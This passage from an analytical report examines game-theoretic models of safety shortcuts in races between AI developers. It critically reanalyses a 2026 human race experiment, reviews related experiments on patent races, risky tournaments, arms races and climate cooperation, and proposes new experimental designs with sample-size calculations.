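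Safety laws could require developers to disclose more relevant facts. The institute lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or on the way. The most useful disclosures for testing race models would be figures that every developer calculates the same way: staff and computing power devoted to safety, dates when testing began and ended, and planned releases that the company postponed. Researchers would also need figures from before a rule took effect, because having to report safety work may itself cause companies to do more of it.

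Outside auditors could check things that published figures don't show, such as whether the model in use is the one the company tested. Anthropic has agreed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's new evaluators as "somewhat embedded". Evaluators' value as a source of data depends on what they may publish. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in the institute's survey, evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before a release, and the company has the final say over its own safety reports. Google DeepMind also keeps the final say over its reports.

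Auditors with access to internal planning documents could record how far ahead or behind a developer believed it was when it set its testing schedule. Players in the models act on what they know about their rivals, and a dated record of the developer's beliefs would give researchers a measure of its lead that does not depend on the safety decision they are trying to explain.

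## An experiment that staged an AI race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online raced each other for money. The game is based on the short race in the evolutionary model that Han wrote with colleagues.

The researchers pre-registered their main question, putting it on record before they collected any data. They asked whether people take more care when unsafe development carries a higher private risk. People did not take more care at the higher of the two risk levels that the researchers had planned to compare. Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the choices for other patterns. The claim in their paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, comes from this later search.

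### The rules

Each participant played a company in a two-company "technological race". The instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose at the same time between developing safely, which moved them 1 step forward, and developing unsafely, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points for the round.

| Own choice | Points if the rival plays Safe | Points if the rival plays Unsafe |
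|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These numbers come from the model, with the income per round set at 4 points and the cost of playing Safe at 1. In a single round, a player earns more by playing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Playing Safe can be worthwhile only because of the risk at the end of the race.

Every race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there was a 20% chance that the race would stop, so the expected length was nine rounds. The instructions wrongly gave this as ten, and the actual average was 9.56. When the race stopped, the player with more steps won a 100-point prize, or the players split it equally if they were tied.

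A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability was

risk of setback = maximum risk × share of the player's own choices that were Unsafe.

The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, or version of the game. At a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in three rounds out of nine faced a 20% risk. Tied players each faced a risk based on their own choices. A loser faced no risk, however many times they had played Unsafe, and did not receive the prize if the winner had a setback.

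Before each new choice, participants saw both players' last moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so information about progress was public. They did not know when the race would end or what the rival would do next. The race was fully decisive, since a lead of half a step guaranteed a win. The two players started with equal capabilities, so one could get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often. Because all three treatments shared these features, the experiment cannot test the models' conflicting predictions about secrecy and openness.

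The stakes were small. Participants received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes, and 100 points were worth another £2.

### What each way of playing was worth

If both players choose Safe in all nine rounds, they tie and get 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they also tie, but each keeps 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 points only if there is no setback. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe player wins the whole prize and, without a setback, keeps 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 points. The table gives expected payoffs over nine rounds.

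| Own play | Rival's play | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

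If players must choose Safe or Unsafe once and keep to it, the type of game depends on the maximum risk. At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival chooses, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, the best choice is to match the rival, which makes the race an assurance game. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only between about 13% and 52%, and none of the three treatments falls in that range.

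Participants could, however, choose again every round. One Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe turns a tie into a win while adding little risk. It raises the expected payoff from 59 to 103 when the maximum risk is 60%, and to 99.4 when the maximum risk is 90%. A participant who hoped to get slightly ahead of such a rival therefore had almost the same incentive in both treatments.

At 90%, a player can also earn more by finishing second. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who opens with Safe and then matches the rival finishes half a step behind. The second-place player keeps 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points for certain, while the winner can expect 11.8. If both players always play Unsafe, each can expect 6.8. A participant who let the rival stay ahead might therefore have been careful, or might have worked out that second place was safer. Coming second doesn't protect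 real developers in this way, because a company that cuts corners on safety and loses the race can still have an accident.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculated equilibria for four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and copying the rival after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. Always Safe is never an equilibrium, since a single Unsafe move beats it. At 10% and 60%, the equilibria consist of always Unsafe and the copying strategy that opens with Unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to open with Safe and then copy each other.

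That last result depends on which strategies the researchers included. Suppose a player at 90% chooses Safe for four rounds and Unsafe from the fifth onwards. A rival who copies cannot respond until round six, and the race may already be over. Averaged over all possible race lengths, this player gets about 64.5 points against the copier, more than the 59 a copier gets against another copier. The equilibrium predictions therefore apply to people who use one of four simple rules, but the participants could use any rule.

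### Raising the risk changed little

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time before the race began, and 27 failed a test of the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and the 2,888 choices they made from the second round on.

The pre-registered comparison was between the 60% and 90% risk treatments. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, with the same speed advantage for Unsafe play, developers learn to be safe once the risk passes 78%, so behaviour should change between the two treatments. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% at 90%. The standardised difference, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread among participants, was −0.027, while a difference of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

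The study could have missed a small effect, but a large one, such as a switch from mostly unsafe to mostly safe play, would have been obvious. With this many participants, the data are compatible with a true difference of roughly 6 or 7 percentage points in either direction, and a little more after accounting for paired players' influence on each other.

The researchers also expected that participants' general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble they picked did not significantly predict Unsafe play. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and found a correlation of −0.015 between a participant's gamble and their rate of Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote that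 paper, so the reanalysis is not fully independent.

The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the first data. Many participants had opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rivals, which the original model did not predict. A revised model suggested that a lower risk would produce clearer differences. Participants in the new treatment chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, about 8 percentage points more than in each of the other two. After correction for three comparisons, both p-values were just under 0.05.

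This is weak evidence that risk mattered. The comparisons treat the two members of a pair as independent, although they reacted to each other throughout the race. The main regressions account for the pairing and for participants' age, sex and nationality, and they show no significant difference between either higher-risk treatment and the 10% treatment.

The researchers also ran the treatments at different times, collecting the 60% data in June and July 2024, the 90% data in August and October, and the 10% data on dates from November 2024 to July 2025. The mix of nationalities differed too, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Randomly assigning participants to all three treatments over the same period would have left such differences to chance and made the comparison much more reliable.

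### Copying the rival

The clearest pattern in the main regressions is that participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. These logistic regressions estimate how the odds of an Unsafe choice change with each of several conditions. In the version with a single effect for each condition, the coefficient on the rival's last action is 0.863, which multiplies the odds by e^0.863, or about 2.4. Someone with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival played Unsafe.

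Pham and colleagues recalculated a fuller version of the regression from the public data, and every coefficient they compared was within 0.002 of the original. This confirms the arithmetic, but a replication would need new participants. They also used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict each choice. The rival's last action accounted for 48% of the predictive weight, compared with 20% for the round number and 14% for the players' relative position.

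The random forest predicted choices poorly. Given one Safe and one Unsafe choice picked at random, it ranked the Unsafe one as more likely to be Unsafe 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rival's last move carried almost half of the predictive weight, but it was only the best of several weak predictors, and most of what made people choose Safe or Unsafe remains unexplained.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from players responding to their rivals. If Ann plays Unsafe in every round and Ben copies her previous move, then from round three onwards each of her Unsafe moves follows one of his, so she appears to be reacting to him although she is ignoring him. Similarly, if two players are both steadily cautious, Safe moves would follow Safe moves even if neither player was responding to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han recognise this problem and describe their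 coefficients as associations rather than effects.

One partial remedy is to give each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play and look at changes around it. The researchers did this with a mixed-effects regression, the form of analysis they had pre-registered. For a participant who had just played Safe in a level race, the coefficient on the rival's last action was 0.282 (p = 0.057), compared with 0.607 in the main regressions. The lower estimate may be too low, because if two players provoke each other early on, the pair's baseline includes part of a real reaction. But the size of the paper's most prominent result depends on the method.

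The two analyses also give different results for participants' own last moves. In the mixed-effects regression, people who had just played Unsafe were much less likely to do so again (coefficient −0.620, p < 0.001). The main regressions show no significant effect, yet Fernández Domingos and Han describe a participant's own last action as the most robust predictor in both analyses.

Even a firm finding that people copy their rivals would not show that the prospect of a prize for coming first had caused the unsafe play, because, as the researchers note, players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often use the same sort of rule. Such a finding would still support the assumption by Han and colleagues that some developers follow conditional strategies.

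### Did falling behind matter?

Four of the six main regressions include race position, measured as a participant's lead over the rival in steps. A negative coefficient means that participants who were behind played Unsafe more than those who were ahead, as the paper's title implies.

The coefficients for position are 0.106, −0.238, 0.065 and −0.296. Only the last is statistically significant, with a p-value just under 0.05. It comes from the most complex regression, which controls for the participant's first move and lets the effect of position vary with what both players did in the previous round. The two positive coefficients come from the simpler regressions, which estimate one effect of position for everyone.

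The coefficient of −0.296 also applies only when both players have just played Safe. Adding the relevant interaction terms to it gives the effect of being one step further ahead in the other cases. The final column shows the same calculation for the mixed-effects regression.

| Own last move | Rival's last move | Most complex main regression | Mixed-effects regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | −0.286 |
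| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.106 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.170 | 0.063 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.205 | 0.297 |

In the main regression, people who were behind played Unsafe more often if they had just played Safe, and less often if they had just played Unsafe. In the mixed-effects regression, only the first row, where both players had just played Safe, supports the paper's title, with a p-value of 0.064. That row covers less than half the race, because participants chose Safe in only about 42% of decisions. Even there the effect is modest. Someone with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe in a level race would have a 57% chance when a full step behind.

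We cannot conclude from this that position has no effect. In this game, a player's lead is half a step for every extra time that they have played Unsafe:

lead = 0.5 × (own Unsafe choices − rival's Unsafe choices).

People who like playing Unsafe therefore tend to be ahead and to keep playing Unsafe. This makes being ahead seem to encourage unsafe play more than it does, and it could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Pham and colleagues raise the same problem when they interpret races between language-model players. Because the lead results entirely from past choices, the regressions cannot easily separate the effect of a person's circumstances from that of their habits. The finding that winners had played Unsafe more often than losers is uninformative for the same reason, since nobody could win outright any other way.

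Pham and colleagues also sorted the human players into four groups by how they played. About half tended to open aggressively and respond in kind, and 39% were cautious starters. Only 5.6% were in the group the paper labels "reciprocal catch-up". The groups overlap considerably, so the percentages are rough, but they provide no evidence that fear of falling behind was the usual motive.

The claim that early momentum matters, with a participant's first move predicting later ones, is similarly fragile. The first move is a significant predictor when the regression leaves out position and both players' last moves, but is significant only at the looser 10% level when the regression includes them.

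### Comparing the model with the choices

Fernández Domingos and Han built a new evolutionary model around the four strategies, with the same imitation rule as the original. At the model's main setting, a player copies another player's strategy 88% of the time if that strategy earns one point more. Pham and colleagues report the share of Unsafe play that the model predicts at this setting.

| Maximum risk | Predicted Unsafe play | Participants' Unsafe play |
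|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model's predicted rates of Unsafe play are off by 35 to 54 percentage points, and it also predicts the main change in the wrong range. It predicts almost no change between 10% and 60%, where participants' behaviour changed most, and a sharp fall between 60% and 90%, where their behaviour barely changed.

The researchers then looked for model settings that fit the data better. They assumed that players try a random strategy 5% of the time, which weakens the influence of earnings on which strategies become common. The fitted model comes much closer to the typical rates of Unsafe play and reproduces their general decline as risk rises.

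This success is less impressive than it looks, because weakening the influence of earnings will bring the predictions closer to the data almost automatically. Always Safe is the mirror image of always Unsafe, and the copier that opens with Safe is the mirror image of the one that opens with Unsafe. If earnings have no influence and people copy one another at random, all four strategies are equally common in the long run, and Unsafe play averages exactly 50% at every level of risk. The participants' rates of Unsafe play were close to that, between 56% and 64%. Weakening the influence of earnings also removes the part of the model that explains why anyone would choose to be safe.

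The researchers also fitted the model to only three typical rates, one for each treatment, after choosing its strategies based on how participants had behaved. To test the fitted model, they would have to keep its current settings and predict the result at a new level of risk, such as 30%, at which the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The failure of the original predictions does not refute the evolutionary model either. Each participant played a single race against one stranger, so nobody could see what others earned and copy them. A closer test would have the same people play many races against changing rivals, with everyone's earnings shown between races. If Unsafe play at 90% were still above half after 20 or 30 races, that would be strong evidence against the model.

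### Redesigning the experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, for instance through transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safety. They tested none of these measures, and they acknowledge that all three treatments were equally competitive. Without a less competitive version for comparison, the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play resulted from racing. Unsafe also paid more in every round, which might have been reason enough to choose it.

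A version without a race would separate the two explanations. Each participant could receive 50 points at the end regardless of progress, with the same risk of losing everything. At a maximum risk of 60%, one Unsafe move by someone paired with a Safe player would then lower the expected total from 59 to about 56. In the race, the same move raises it to 103. If participants still played Unsafe more than half the time, competition for the prize could not be the main explanation. Dividing the prize 60–40 instead of giving it all to the winner would provide an intermediate case.

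Future experiments could also vary the number of players to test the prediction that more rivals make a race more dangerous. This experiment had two players throughout, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

One rule change would make the disaster shared, with a winner's setback wiping out both players' earnings. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who deliberately finishes half a step behind a rival who always plays Unsafe would then expect 1.7 points instead of 16.6, so finishing second would no longer offer protection. Each player would also be harmed by the other's recklessness, as in most models of catastrophic AI risk.

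Researchers could measure how people respond to a rival by having them play against a computer program and telling them that its moves are random. Any difference between their choices after a Safe move and after an Unsafe one would then be an effect of that move. But people have little reason to retaliate against a program whose moves don't depend on theirs. Alternatively, researchers could keep human pairs but have the computer reverse one move in ten at random, after warning both players that this may happen. Comparing what people do after reversed and unreversed moves would show how they react to moves their rival did not choose.

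A player also loses half a step when the rival moves Unsafe, so even this design would mix retaliation with the fear of falling behind. Giving one randomly chosen player in each pair a half-step head start would separate the two, because position would no longer reflect past conduct, at least in the first round. This would directly test the claim in the paper's title without complicated statistics.

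The main findings came from exploratory analysis, so they also need to be tested on a fresh sample with a regression chosen in advance. If the true coefficient on race position is −0.296, a repeat of the same design would need about 340 pairs, twice as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Further changes to the experiment would help test points on which the race models disagree. Hiding the rival's progress from some pairs would test the effect of information, and awarding the prize by a lottery weighted towards the leader would make the race less decisive. Researchers could also pay participants for correctly predicting their rival's next move before making their own. Fernández Domingos and Han asked about expectations only in a survey after the race, when participants already knew what their rivals had done. Earlier predictions would show whether people play Unsafe because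 they expect their rival to do so, as in an assurance game, or regardless of what they expect.

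## Experiments on innovation races, risky contests and shared disasters

Economists and psychologists have tested individual parts of the race models in games about patents, lotteries, rockets and climate change. None of these games has every feature of a race between AI developers, but several include a comparison that the 2026 race experiment lacked, such as a version of the task without a competitor or one in which players cannot see what their rivals have.

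### Speed against care

The race models assume that competitors take less care in order to be faster. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, tested this with 260 students at Arizona State University to learn about scientists who rush to publish first. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles, turned tiles over one at a time to reveal yellow or blue, and guessed which colour the grid contained more of. A correct guess earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. Some students had 20 minutes to solve as many grids as they could. The others each raced against the recorded play of an earlier student, and scored nothing on a grid if they answered after that student had got it right.

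Students who were racing turned over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their chance of answering correctly fell by 7 percentage points. Turning over fewer tiles was a sensible response to the rules. Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a student facing a careful rival usually does best to answer no later than the rival does.

In a second version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before turning over each tile, so they could also get ahead by working harder. Racing students again turned over about three fewer tiles and lost 7 points of accuracy. They showed no clear gain in arithmetic speed, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small one. The researchers had pre-registered their main analyses.

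This is good evidence for the assumption that rivalry reduces care, at least when a mistake harms only the person who makes it. It is not evidence of a race to the bottom, because the recorded rivals had played without competition and could not speed up in response. Two live players might have checked even less.

### Level races and uneven ones

In *Racing to the precipice*, a leader takes little care when its rival is close behind but can be safe when far ahead. Patent-race experiments test part of this, which is whether rivals compete hardest when they are level.

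In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, 94 participants each played ten two-player races. In every period, each player bought 0, 1 or 2 points of progress, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units of experimental money. If both bought at least 1, each gained an extra point, representing what firms learn from each other's research. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units, and players who tied shared the prize. Both could see all past choices.

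The theory predicts that tied players will each buy 2 points per period until the end. If both start at zero, this takes six periods and costs each player 4.8 units. Each gets half the prize and is left with 5.2 units, or 10.4 for the pair, compared with the 16.8 they could have had by coordinating. If one player is at least 2 points ahead, the theory predicts that the other will give up and the leader will continue at the cheaper pace of 1 point per period.

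Participants partly followed this pattern. In the longer races, they bought an average of 1.65 points per period when level, 1.47 when leading and 0.84 when behind. Those who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Followers gave up less completely than the theory predicts, although the theory does predict some spending by those only 1 point behind.

An earlier patent-race experiment, reported by Zizzo in 2002, had different results. According to Kassab and Xie's review, leaders invested no more than followers, and investment did not change with the gap between them as the theory predicted. The results of investment were uncertain in Zizzo's experiment, whereas in the newer one a player who bought 2 points always moved forward at least 2 points. This difference in the role of luck may explain the conflicting results. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model similarly predicts that players react less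 to a close race when luck has more influence on who wins. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, so testing this explanation would require varying luck within one experiment.

Spending in these games increased speed without creating danger. A developer that raises more money to pay for extra speed doesn't have to cut its safety work. The results support the models' account of when competition is most intense, but they don't show what developers give up to compete.

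### Taking risks to win

A contestant can also try to win by gambling. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed a tournament in which gambling was always a mistake. Each of their 192 students started every round with 100 units and could bet any amount in a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. In most versions, a winning bet paid back four times the stake. The contestant with the most units at the end of the round received a cash prize, and the others received nothing.

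The best bet is zero, though most students bet more. A contestant who bets less than each of three rivals finishes first whenever all three lose, which happens 51% of the time (0.8³), while the highest bettor can finish first only by winning the lottery.

| Contestants | Did they learn the winner's total? | Winning bet pays | Average bet | Bets of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 10 times | 52.1 | 18% |
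| 4 | Yes | 4 times | 50.5 | 20% |
| 4 | No | 4 times | 36.7 | 28% |
| 2 | No | 4 times | 17.8 | 63% |

Hiding the winner's total reduced the average bet by about 14 units, and cutting the number of contestants from four to two reduced it by a further 19. Neither difference was statistically significant in the first round, before anyone had received feedback. With feedback, students bet more after a round in which the winner had a high total. They never saw the losers' totals and apparently learned only from the lucky winners.

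The effect of group size agrees with the common prediction that more rivals mean more danger, but for a different reason. An extra rival makes recklessness worthwhile in the race models, but it was never worthwhile in this experiment, so Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that winners take risks. If executives do the same, a crowded race could be more dangerous than the equilibrium models predict. The results are probably less certain than the statistical tests imply, because the tests count each student separately even though the students stayed in the same groups for 15 rounds and those with feedback reacted to one another. The 56 students in each feedback version made up only 14 groups.

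Leaders in tournaments are usually expected to play safe and followers to gamble. Nieken and Sliwka examined this in a 2010 experiment on how a contestant's position partway through the contest affects risk-taking. *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016) describes the result as more complex when the contestants' luck is correlated. If two gambles succeed or fail together, a leader can protect its lead by copying the follower's gamble, so both may take the risk. Two AI developers that bet on the same untested training method would be in a similar position.

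### What players know about their rivals

Brookins and colleagues' own experiment tested how information and competitive pay interact. In it, 400 Florida State University students did a forecasting task. For each forecast, a student saw 15 face-down cards, each red or green, and had to name the majority colour after turning over at least five. Students had 100 turns in each block of forecasts, so checking fewer cards per forecast let them make more forecasts, with less evidence for each. They scored a point for a correct forecast and lost one for an error.

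Some students earned $1.50 per point. Others competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned $2.50 per point, the bottom scorer $0.50 and the rest $1.50. After the first block, some students learned nothing about the others in their group, while the rest saw the others' scores, their average number of cards checked, or both.

When participants had no information about others, competitive pay was associated with about one fewer forecast per block, indicating slightly more care, though this result was only weakly significant. When they had information, competitive pay was associated with about one more forecast. Both differences are modest relative to the average of around 13 forecasts. The theory predicts no difference, because checking five cards is the best strategy in every version.

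Risk-taking also varied with a student's position. Among competing students who saw only scores, each extra point behind the leader was associated with about half a forecast more in the next block. But students also took more risk as they moved further ahead of the bottom scorer, which doesn't fit a simple explanation in which fear of losing drives people to cut corners. The estimate comes from only 16 groups, half of them competing.

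Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, studied another kind of information, the number of rivals. They placed 216 students in 36 groups of six. In each round, a student could take a fixed payment or enter a contest for 120 points. Entrants chose how much to invest, and each one's chance of winning was their share of the total investment. Before investing, entrants in half the groups learned how many others had entered.

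The theory again predicts that disclosure will make no difference on average. When the payment for staying out was 6 points, disclosure led more students to enter but had no detectable effect on how much entrants invested. When the payment was 48 points, fewer students entered, and disclosure raised entrants' average investment from 28.9 to 45.7 points over the last 15 of the 40 main rounds. Students who didn't know the number of entrants invested less, perhaps because they might have been alone and certain to win. Those who knew they had only one or two rivals invested far more than the equilibrium amount, which is 30 points for a contest between two entrants.

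For AI, the result suggests that announcing that there are few serious competitors could intensify a race. But participants in this experiment invested effort, and investing more of it put nobody in danger.

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) is the closest of these experiments to the race models' comparison of private and public information. In its arms-race game, 228 students played in pairs for 13 rounds. They earned a few Australian dollars from a lottery in each of the first 12 rounds and could spend A$1 on a rocket, called a "token" in the instructions. For A$1.50, a player could also strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past lottery earnings and 90% of future ones. A strike with equal numbers ruined both players, and a strike by the player with fewer rockets ruined only the striker.

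Striking costs money and gains nothing, so players who care only about their earnings should never strike or buy rockets. But a player who fears that the other will strike may want to strike first.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets visible | 29 | 13 | A$7.22 |
| Rival's rockets hidden | 29 | 3 | A$7.60 |
| Visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 | A$2.43 |
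| The same, with a chance to trade | 26 | 7 | A$3.27 |

Hiding the rival's rockets cut the number of pairs with a strike from 13 to 3, and the student who made one of those three strikes said it was a mistake. Secrecy did not reduce spending. In 16 of the hidden pairs, one player was ahead at some point, but nobody used the advantage because nobody could see it. The 58 pairs played separately, so they are independent observations, and the difference in strikes is too large to put down to chance.

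A one-rocket lead guarantees a successful strike, so this is a fully decisive contest, and the result fits both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The danger is different, however, because a visible small lead tempts the leader to attack, whereas in a race model it makes the leader reckless with its own technology.

The second danger grew in the head-start version, where the number of pairs with a strike rose to 21 out of 30. Fifteen of those strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Abbink and colleagues infer that a wide gap keeps the peace, much as a long lead does in the race models. But wide gaps take time to build, and nine of the leaders struck in the first round, when the gap could only be half a rocket. Some peaceful pairs may therefore have reached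 a wide gap because they had stayed peaceful.

In the trading version, the players could divide A$7 each round instead of taking their lottery earnings, which were at most A$3.40 each. If they failed to agree on the shares, each kept only the lottery earnings. A strike ended the trading for good. The number of pairs with a strike fell to 7 out of 26, but spending on rockets stayed about the same, so players kept their defences even when they had something to lose from conflict.

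Across these experiments, showing people more about their competitors often made them compete harder or take more risks, and never clearly made them more careful while competing. This supports Armstrong and colleagues' view that information adds danger, but only indirectly. The students learned about winners' results, the number of entrants, or the weapons that players had chosen to buy, whereas players in the race models learn about capabilities that they did not choose.

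### Disasters that harm everyone

In all the tournaments above, a reckless player mainly harms their own prospects. Experiments on climate cooperation come closer to a shared disaster. In a 2008 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, students played in groups of six. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the version, that everyone lost everything.

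A student who pays an equal share of the target, €20, is certain to keep the other €20 if the group reaches it. A student who pays nothing in a group that misses the target can expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Five of the ten groups facing the 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none of ten at 10%.

Higher shared risk therefore produced more restraint, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. In the 2026 race experiment, raising a private risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. The results may differ because the harm in the climate game was shared, or because that game had no prize for coming first, so nobody could win by letting the fund fall short. Even so, half the groups fell short of the target at the highest risk, although sharing the contributions equally would have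 left everyone better off.

The climate players knew exactly how much restraint would prevent the disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared this situation with one in which players knew only a range for the threshold. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided catastrophe, while groups that knew only the range contributed too little and almost always failed to avoid it. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be had much less effect.

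When players know the threshold, the problem is an assurance game. If the others contribute enough to bring the group close to the threshold, the last contribution prevents the disaster and is well worth making. When the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, the game is much more like a prisoner's dilemma, because one more contribution only slightly lowers the chance of disaster and each player is tempted to leave it to someone else.

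This complicates the claim that ignorance is safest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, players are most careful when they know nothing about anyone's capability, but they know exactly how safety affects the chance of disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg's players did badly because they lacked that second kind of knowledge. AI developers lack both kinds. Keeping rivals' progress secret might reduce racing, while research showing how much precaution is enough might make it easier to agree on restraint.

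### A design for testing information

None of the experiments described here compares all three of the models' information conditions, in which players know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. An experiment with simple rules could compare them.

Two strangers play one race. The computer gives each a capability between 0 and 300 points, with every value equally likely. Both then choose a safety level at the same time, from 0 to 100, where 100 is total safety. Scores and the chance of disaster follow the rules of *Racing to the precipice*. In the first version, the higher score always wins. The winner receives £10 and the other player £2, unless there is a disaster, in which case both receive nothing. A player therefore receives 80% less from a rival's safe victory than from their own, which sets enmity at 0.8.

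When both capabilities are public, a leader who is 40 points ahead should therefore choose a safety level of 50. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following predictions for the average race.

| What players know | Winner's average safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 100 | 0% |
| Only their own | 88 | 12% |
| Both capabilities | 76 | 24% |

In the second version, a lottery weighted towards the higher score decides the winner. Researchers could use the formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, counting 100 points as one unit of performance. With decisiveness set at 4, a player whose score was 20 points higher would win 69% of the time. Before fixing the decisiveness value, researchers would have to solve the model for these payoffs and look for a value at which it predicts that public information is safer than private information. If luck mattered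 too much, cutting safety would bring so little advantage that everyone should choose a safety level of 100, whether information was public or private.

Different results would then count against different claims.

- **Armstrong and colleagues:** when the higher score always wins, players who know nothing are no safer than players who know everything. It would also count against the model if leaders took no more care when their lead was longer.
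- **Emery-Xu and colleagues:** public information is more dangerous than private in the first version, and remains just as much more dangerous when the lottery decides the winner.

The first result would also count against Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, because it approaches the older model as races become decisive. The design cannot test Fudenberg and Koh's claim that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain, because that test would require players to interact over many periods.

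Comparisons between conditions are more informative than the exact percentages. Some participants will dislike causing a loss to a stranger and choose more safety than the payments alone justify. Others will make mistakes, and where predicted safety is 100, any mistake lowers it. A disaster rate of 10% among players who know nothing would therefore be only weak evidence against the model, provided the rates in the other conditions were clearly higher.

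### How many pairs it would take

The two players in a pair affect each other, so each pair should count as one observation, measured by the winner's safety level. The number of pairs needed in each of two conditions is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

Here d is the difference between the conditions, measured in standard deviations. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

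The predicted gap between private and public information is about 12 points of safety. If everyone played the equilibrium exactly, safety levels would vary with a standard deviation of about 28 points, simply because capabilities differ. Real people are less consistent, so suppose the standard deviation is 36. The gap is then 0.34 standard deviations, and

n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.1156 ≈ 136 pairs in each condition.

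Three information conditions and two levels of decisiveness make six versions, which would need a total of 816 pairs, or 1,632 people. The 2026 race experiment used 172 pairs in total. With 29 pairs per version, as in the arms-race game, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.74 standard deviations or larger.

The test of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model needs its own sample-size calculation because it examines whether the gap between private and public information changes with decisiveness. If the gap reverses, from 0.34 in one direction to 0.34 in the other, about 68 pairs in each of the four versions would be enough. If luck only closes the gap, the test would need about 271 pairs per version. A study with 136 pairs per version could therefore detect a reversal but might miss a weaker effect.

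Playing many races would help people understand the game. In the patent races, play moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of the sessions. But if eight people keep changing partners, their choices affect one another, so the group counts as one observation instead of four. It would be cheaper to have participants practise against a computer that plays by a fixed rule and then play a single race against a person, because eight people would still provide four observations.

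## Whether participants' choices carry over to companies

A laboratory race between strangers is evidence about AI developers only if four premises hold. The participants have to be enough like the people who run the companies. A few pounds have to influence choices in much the same way as billions of dollars. One person deciding alone has to behave like an organisation, and the game's payoffs have to resemble those that developers face. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were true (0.8⁴). A finding could still be true of developers if a premise failed, but the experiment would give little reason to think so.

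### The dispute over the laboratory

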